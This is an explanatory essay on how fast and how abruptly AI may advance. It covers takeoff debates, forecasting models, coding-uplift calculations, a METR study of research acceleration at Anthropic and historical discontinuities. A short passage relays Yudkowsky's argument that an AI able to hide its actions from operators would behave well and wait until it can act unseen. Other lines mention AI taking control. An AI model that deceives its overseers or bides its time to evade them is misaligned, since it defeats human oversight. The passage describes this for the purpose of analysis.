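# Gradual or abrupt AI progress, and how public bets test the forecasts

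## How soon and how abruptly AI will advance

Researchers and forecasters disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance and how soon it will affect the economy. Some expect AI to automate AI research within a few years and then improve very quickly. Others expect steady improvement that businesses and governments will take decades to absorb. Both camps have made predictions about company revenue, investment and economic growth based on their views, and some members have publicly bet on the results.

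People often mix up two questions in this dispute. The first is when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most expert mental work. Forecasters call an estimate of that date a timeline. The second is whether AI will reach that level, and advance beyond it, smoothly or in a jump. The period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it is usually called takeoff, and it may be short or long. A discontinuity is a jump far above what the earlier trend of a measure predicted, so fast growth along a trend does not count as one. For example, if a company's sales have doubled every year for ten years, an eleventh doubling is an enormous increase but not a discontinuity, because it continues the trend.

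The common terms make it easy to confuse how fast AI advances with how abruptly. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, an entry in that forum's glossary, treats "slow" and "fast" as synonyms for "soft" and "hard". The textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes that people often use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "foom" interchangeably, but it also describes a fast takeoff that is continuous. The words for speed have no fixed meanings either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by AI Impacts, defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Other writers use "slow" for a takeoff that could be over within a few years.

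Forecasts differ on whether advanced AI will come soon or late, and gradually or abruptly, which gives four combinations. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes superhuman AI arriving soon, through continuous but very fast growth. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to expecting it soon and abruptly. His argument for a jump doesn't depend on a date, but the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Yudkowsky seriously suggested AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to come late and gradually. None of the main disputants has forecast late and abrupt progress, but the position is coherent, and Alexander sketches it as a few decades of useful toys and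 specialist programs until somebody finds the missing piece.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put a 25% chance on transformative AI by 2040 and a 30% chance on a hard takeoff. He therefore thought later dates and gradual progress were both more likely, and a commenter under the post guessed that his example was why people had come to treat the two views as one.

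### The argument from 2008 to 2018

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over the shape of AI progress in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Yudkowsky's case rested on feedback, which *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky 2008) illustrated with two bond owners, one who spends the interest and one who reinvests it. Spent interest adds up linearly, y = mt. With reinvested interest, the rate of growth depends on the amount already there, dy/dt = my, so growth is exponential, y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own algorithms is like the second owner, because it uses each gain in ability to produce the next.

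Yudkowsky did not think that AI would follow this equation, and he doubted that any mathematics could predict the path. He made only a qualitative prediction, that the loop should either peter out, as improvements stop yielding further improvements, or explode. Only an exactly right rate of diminishing returns would hold it to a pace people could follow. He also expected a discontinuity when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. A reader objected under the post that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow progress from fast.

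Hanson (2008), in *What Core Argument?*, objected to Yudkowsky's view, which he took to mean that a single AI could grow within about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He estimated that this would require over twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or some sixty doublings. In his experience, any growing system has dozens of factors that affect one another, including diminishing returns, and the combined result is usually exponential growth with rare shifts to a faster rate. For growth to explode, the feedback loop would have to be much stronger than everything that damps it.

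Yudkowsky denied that he was predicting a one-week takeoff. He pictured some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, followed by rapid improvement. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, posted the next day, he wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. He and Hanson disagreed more about whether there was such a critical point, which Hanson doubted, than about how long the takeoff would last.

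A decade later, Christiano argued for gradual progress in his post "Takeoff Speeds". He agreed that AI would one day improve AI and that this would lead to runaway growth, but he expected no discontinuity. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will change the world a good deal before any AI is great at it.

### Christiano's test

To make this claim measurable, Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces. Under his test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year doubling. If a quantity doubles in n years, its yearly growth rate g satisfies (1 + g)^n = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1.

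| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even "slow" progress, as the test defines it, includes a period of what economists would call explosive growth, at about 19% a year, before growth speeds up further. That is nearly seven times the rate in 2022, when Astral Codex Ten described the test and world output was doubling about every 25 years.

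A slow takeoff may not feel slow. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, which, together with ordinary human growth, more than doubles the total. If human output grows at 3% a year, total output grows by roughly 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in those four years and just over 100% in the next. Christiano's test classes this as a slow takeoff, even though annual growth rises from about 4% to just over 100% in five years.

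In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's post passage by passage, and the two then talked at length (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky expected economic growth of around 5% a year to continue until an AI abruptly ended the world, without output first doubling over four years. He granted that something underlying always changes continuously. For example, the first nuclear pile to go critical was almost critical an hour earlier. But he denied that a design with 95% of the final technology must have even 10% of its effect. His favourite example was the chimpanzee, which has most of the human brain's machinery but has never built a power plant. He also thought regulators would keep useful but imperfect AI off the market, so it would barely show up in official output figures.

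Christiano replied to the chimpanzee analogy that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused potential. He expected companies, by contrast, to optimize AI for usefulness all along and to adopt any easy improvement as soon as they found it. This seems a good reply, but it leaves open whether AI research has thresholds of its own, which companies could cross without foreseeing them.

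Part of the disagreement is about which quantity to measure. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, but a person watching only the effects would see a jump.

### The two texts of April 2025

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, describes the feedback loop that Yudkowsky had described, but has it speed up progress gradually. As co-author Eli Lifland retold the scenario in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), AI speeds up progress in AI software by 1.5x in early 2026, comes close to automating coding in early 2027, and reaches superintelligence about a year after coding is fully automated. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated speedups of 5x, 25x, 250x and 2,000x at four successive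 milestones, and their simulation fills in the values between them. But they also gave a 15% chance that a step would be skipped because the first AI to match the best coders would already match the best researchers.

Anyone who had extrapolated the old growth rate would still be badly wrong by the end of such a year, because the rate itself rises. Progress is continuous in this picture because each stage grows out of the one before it, with no missing piece that changes everything on arrival. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which the AI 2027 team wrote with its critics, states that progress "will be continuous", with a rapid acceleration around the time AI automates AI research. The team's one-year takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale and shorter than the two years Yudkowsky was ready to allow in 2008, so their view differs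 from his far more in the shape of progress than in its speed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published *AI 2027*, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 by publication, and the others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the same group's December revision, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, in large part because the group expected less help from AI before that point. A forecaster can move the date this much and still expect a fast takeoff once it comes.

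On 15 April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology". Its argument for gradual change is mostly about the economy rather than AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods can improve suddenly, but they argue that the economy cannot keep pace, however fast methods improve, because firms must first build products and then reorganize their work around them. In a reply titled *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and make today's judgments about what AI cannot do irrelevant.

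So both sides could in principle see AI ability rise sharply and still disagree about next year's output. A claim that progress will be gradual or abrupt means little without a specified measure.

### Why the disputants turned to money and bets

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that they should make testable predictions about the next five years, but they had difficulty finding one that would distinguish their views. Christiano offered to forecast what people would pay for AI, how many jobs it would do, or its score on any current benchmark, and he asked Yudkowsky to propose other measures if these were the wrong ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the difficulty was that Christiano expected steady growth while Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly died, so events would look the same under both views until the last moment.

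Yudkowsky listed events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling over four years before the world ends and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano offered to bet on growth. Under his draft terms, Yudkowsky would win if, for example, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. But Christiano admitted that a bet that pays out just before the end of the world is unsatisfying. They settled for a bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, though Christiano thought it bore only weakly on their deeper disagreement.

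Bets on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, are also hard to settle because AGI is hard to define. One common definition requires AI to perform every economically valuable task, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automation keeps changing which tasks are valuable. Forecasters who want a clear outcome use narrower definitions. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the question about "human-machine intelligence parity" used exam problems in mathematics, physics and computer science as the test, and forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that definition so diluted that we would learn little from a "yes" about AI's effect on professional work.

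Company accounts and official statistics are easier to judge because they don't depend on a definition of intelligence. Companies report what they earn and spend, and government agencies publish figures for output and employment. The forecasts often use three financial terms. Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so $1 billion in a month becomes $12 billion. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI companies are mainly data centers and chips. A valuation is the price of a whole company implied by what investors pay for part of it. Astral Codex Ten put the AI company Anthropic's valuation at $60 billion in April 2025, which would make a 1% stake worth $600 million.

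Such figures are useful for testing the forecasts of Narayanan and Kapoor against those of *AI 2027*, because the two sides expect visibly different economies within a few years. They are much less useful for testing Yudkowsky's view. If output stays on its trend until an AI kills everyone, the statistics will seem to support the gradualists right up to that point.

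## Why some forecasters expect rapid acceleration soon

The short-timeline view is that AI able to do most expert mental work will probably arrive within a few years. It rests mostly on the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described in 2008, in which AI helps to build better AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since quantified this loop. In November 2026 it moved its forecast dates much earlier, after METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying the loop at Anthropic.

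### How the loop works

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) repeats the reasoning that OpenBrain can go faster the more of its research it can automate.

The loop starts with the large amount of software that AI developers write to prepare data, run training and score the results. An AI that writes this software well lets the same staff try more ideas each month. AI agents can then take over running experiments, so that one researcher can follow several at once. The last step is better research taste, the forecasters' term for skill at choosing which experiments are worth running and drawing the right lesson from them. Better taste produces more progress from the same number of chips. All these gains go into the next model, which does a larger share of the work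 on its successor.

Forecasters use "effective compute" to put the gains on one scale. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines its growth as how much more computing power a company would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. AI researchers can speed up algorithmic progress fairly directly, but they can do much less to increase computing power, which requires more chips and data centers.

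The AI Futures Project marks progress around the loop with two milestones. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would prefer it alone to the best human researchers working without AI. In early 2026 the group thought AI was helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of the research. By August, Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the group's forecasts, was citing preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

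### Where it could stall

Speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If coding takes up half of a researcher's week, even instantaneous coding would let them get through the same mix of work only twice as fast. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

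Computing power is the next constraint, because a company usually has to train a model to test an idea, and having more ideas doesn't give it more chips. For this reason, the AI Futures Project estimated that doubling coding speed would speed up AI software research by much less than 2x. The group also expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly than before, which would hold back progress even as AI helped more.

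Lifland worries about data, which the group's model assumes improves in proportion to algorithms. He guesses that AI would arrive a little later if the model treated data separately, at least where AI-generated data is a poor substitute for real data. Retraining also takes time, and a better algorithm doesn't contribute to the loop until someone has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its model until August 2026, and adding it made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. Halstead suspected that the model still lacked other such delays, so he gave a 25% chance that takeoff must last at least six months, regardless of the simulation's result.

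He also said that technical skill might improve faster than reliability. If an AI writes excellent code but draws unsound conclusions, or doesn't do what its users intended, people have to keep checking its work and the speedup levels off. All these limits apply inside AI companies, and firms elsewhere may adapt much more slowly.

### The coding uplift calculation

Until August 2026 the group predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive using METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up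 programmers' work. They prefer coding uplift, and the simplest version of that method fits on one line.

Programmers without AI work at 1x, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. The model assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. If uplift is u₀ today and uplift minus 1 doubles every d months, then after t months

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

and uplift reaches a target U after

t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u₀ − 1)).

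In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for present uplift, 20x for the Automated Coder, and 5 months for the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, so uplift would reach 20x in May 2028, counting from mid-August. On this path, uplift is 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November, and about half of the total increase comes in the last five months.

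The result depends much more on some inputs than others. Each row of this table changes one of Kokotajlo's medians and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Input changed | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
| Present uplift 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
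| Target 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The target is a guess, but it has the least effect on the forecast. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The forecast depends most on the doubling time, because the wait is proportional to it, and the evidence for the doubling time is poor.

That evidence comes from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25x with one model and 4x with another seven months later. Uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase, or one doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. He accepted that the staff probably exaggerate, but argued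 that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration was growing. His argument requires comparable surveys, and these two weren't. The earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey.

Other researchers had already criticised such surveys. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked Anthropic to disclose the survey question and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people are bad at judging their own speedup.

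Present uplift is almost as uncertain. Measured speedups are far below those that Anthropic's staff report. In METR's first experiment, with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. A follow-up measured speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. METR (2026) thought the follow-up results were too low, because the programmers who gained most from AI were reluctant to join a study that might make them work without it. The follow-up also paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first experiment, which probably put off more of them.

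A reader raised a more basic objection in a comment on the August post. A large speedup for human programmers doesn't show that AI could do the job without them, just as a car's speed doesn't show that it can drive itself. The full model addresses this by tracking the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The doubling time gets shorter as AI becomes able to do the last of these tasks. The model also accounts for changes in computing power and staff.

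Kokotajlo's overall forecast in August was therefore earlier than the simple calculation, with a median of November 2027. He gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's 10% and 90% dates were June 2027 and October 2070, with a median of January 2030. Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, and they feed into the same model. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have steered toward their existing views without noticing, and that Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before he set his own uplift inputs.

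### The revisions from April 2025 to August 2026

When *AI 2027* came out, the group's model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he had added time for unknown mistakes in the model, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. The new model of December 2025 assumed less help from AI along the way and moved the dates later. Two revisions after that moved the medians for the Automated Coder earlier.

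| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In February 2026, the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated how fast reality had moved relative to each numerical prediction, and put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* had predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while company valuations and AI's speedup of software research were behind it. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's corrected curve, or 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.

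The AI Futures Project got the 65% figure by averaging over categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If each prediction counts equally, the average is 75% and the median 84%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It would come about a year later if computing power and staff grew more slowly, as the group expected.

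AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, explains the first move back toward earlier dates. After METR revised its time horizon measure and new models continued the fast recent trend, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgment about one model, which shows how much the time horizon method left to opinion.

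In August the dates moved less, because of new methods and a new grading of the scenario's predictions. After dropping some old predictions and changing how it scored others, the group estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive 28 months after the scenario's publication instead of 21, in mid-2027. The scenario's largest numerical miss was on how much the public would care about AI. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. The group stated for the first time that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival won't show that the forecasts were wrong if a government or the companies slow AI down.

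### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to extracts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and records of computing power, staffing and code, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews.

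The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's ability. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's chart, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduced in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows the yearly gain rising from about 15 points to about 29. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and that a true figure of 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising.

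AI's share of this acceleration is harder to establish. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did little research entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

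Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the support for the finding about training compute. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the evidence together. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. This is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but much of the later forecasting depends on the 80% estimate, which is a guess from evidence that almost nobody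 else can see.

METR gave several reasons why it might be overstating the acceleration. The index mostly covers tasks with a clear goal and a checkable answer. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. But METR also noted that some growth rates had risen again recently, and that the index had sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects had grown.

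The study also bears on Hanson's old objection that diminishing returns would weaken the loop. METR's researchers had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power. But they found no serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months. They were not confident about this, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more.

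### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compared its estimate with the schedule in the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has sped progress up by a factor of about 1.7. They put that speedup five months ahead of the scenario. A grading in August had found progress still behind the scenario overall, but it averaged many measures, and AI's speedup of research was among the furthest behind.

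Progress also depends on computing power, so employees' work has to speed up by considerably more than 1.7x to speed up overall progress by 1.7x. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%. In August he had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, and his co-authors had expected it later. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

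The group's simpler methods gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The latest date came from extending the staff's self-reported uplift exponentially, as in the August calculation. Extending Anthropic's own record of how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027. The group also used its full model, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. The median date in these was February 2027, and it moved later when the group also required a 1.2x speedup in May 2026.

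The filtered result deserves less weight than its precision suggests. A model that gave an observation less than a 4% chance may have wrong assumptions that filtering can't fix, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't determine why its prediction was off. They published quickly and admitted that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusions.

Mowshowitz reacted less dramatically to the same report. He thought anyone following reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, should have changed their forecasts months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

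### A break in the trend or a steeper curve

METR found a change in the slope of Anthropic's scores, not a discontinuity, which would be a jump in the scores themselves. After a year of gaining 29 points instead of 15, Anthropic's models were about 14 points above the old trend line, or roughly one extra year of progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, so a steady gain in points means exponential growth in effective compute. Under that model, METR found a switch from one exponential rate to a faster one.

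The switch may not have been sudden either. If a curve bends upward smoothly, a straight line fitted to its later part will always be steeper than one fitted to its earlier part, and the join will look like a break. The trend had also changed before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress accelerated on several measures around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Much like METR, it warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

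The choice of models also matters. Mowshowitz points out that the publicly released models alone left room to argue that there had been a single step up at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. In the spring, Todd thought a larger model was a more plausible explanation than a feedback loop, as he wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times the size, and a company can't keep scaling up its models that quickly. METR's finding on training compute counts against this explanation, though Anthropic removed the evidence for that finding. By November, Todd was extrapolating Anthropic's automation record to nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027.

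Christiano, the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, has also come to expect very fast progress soon. According to Mowshowitz, he said in November that AI could take control within 6 to 12 months. His case for gradual progress was about the order of events, so this short timeline does not contradict it. He expected an AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come first, and an AI that roughly doubles one company's pace while people still direct the research is much like that.

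The next year of scores should help distinguish between the explanations. If the speedup was a one-off gain, Anthropic's models should keep improving by about 29 points a year or slow toward the old rate. If the loop is driving it, the yearly gain should keep growing as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland and colleagues' forecast doesn't require further speedup from automation, because their extension of the recent pace already gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027.

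## Why others expect gradual change

People expect gradual change for three different reasons. Paul Christiano argues that AI's abilities will grow without a jump, because people will build and sell a weaker version of each powerful system first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that businesses and institutions will take decades to absorb AI, even if its abilities jump. Some economists argue that the tasks AI can't do will limit output, however well it does the rest.

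These arguments partly conflict. Christiano expects weaker AI to change the economy a great deal before the most powerful AI exists, which requires businesses to adopt the weaker AI quickly. If AI transforms many industries within a few years, Christiano will have been right about the order of events, but adoption will have been faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

### Weaker versions come first

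Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a product is usually easier to make and almost as useful. If many people are trying to make the product, one of them will probably finish the worse version first. Investors have a reason to fund that version as soon as it is profitable. By the time the better one arrives, companies have already made the easy gains, so the improvement is modest.

As his chimpanzee example suggests, Yudkowsky thinks the weaker version may be nearly useless. He extends the point to business in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), where he says he knows of no earlier company that had almost all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. In AI, he says that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added very little to existing technology yet broke the trend in how well programs played. He also describes how a small gain in an AI's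 ability to deceive its operators can completely change its behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions from them has a reason to behave well and wait, while one that can hide all of them has a reason to act.

Some proposed thresholds look less likely given competition. One argument for a jump near human level is that extra hardware might bring outsized gains. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that, if so, developers would already be using enormous amounts of hardware by then. A jump would require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly.

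### How often past technologies jumped

The research group AI Impacts also studied how often technologies had improved abruptly in the past. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridge spans and the strength of chess programs.

For each trend, the researchers extrapolated the past rate of progress and measured how many years early each new data point came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and has now reached 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers counted discontinuities of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a discontinuity robust if, in their judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed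 from it.

| | All jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

One event can cause jumps in several trends. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, and the 14 jumps that were large and robust came from ten of those events.

The researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats these shares as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even in this sample, large and robust jumps accounted for only 14% of the progress in an average trend. Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

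Some of the ten events support Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. Aeroplanes improved for years after 1903 without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the required distance of about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Steady progress in speed and range had produced a jump in the record. AI could follow the same pattern if its agents became very fast while still too unreliable to use, and then became reliable enough. But Grace notes that such jumps can be predictable. Anyone who had compared the trends for rockets and planes could have foreseen that the first intercontinental missiles would break the speed record for delivering weapons by a wide margin.

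Other events on the list were more spectacular than useful. The SS *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month, and a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but the group found no clear gain in energy per dollar.

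Grace found the same pattern across the whole sample. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps, while all other trends averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's view that sudden changes mostly happen in qualities that nobody is trying hard to improve. Grace did not test that explanation and listed the effect of effort as an open question.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey jumped ahead by as much as ten years of progress at its earlier rate. One was the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition, which a program called AlexNet cut sharply in 2012. Two trends, neither of them in Go, are too few to show much about AI.

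Progress can speed up sharply and still be continuous. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier records. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends. METR's study of Anthropic likewise found a steeper slope and no jump, so its result isn't evidence against continuity. Evidence of continuity therefore doesn't show whether institutions will have time to adapt.

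### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect gradual change that doesn't depend on how smoothly AI improves. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, and some readers came over to Narayanan and Kapoor's view because of this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the two warned that these readers might have misunderstood it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require new laws and new kinds of organization.

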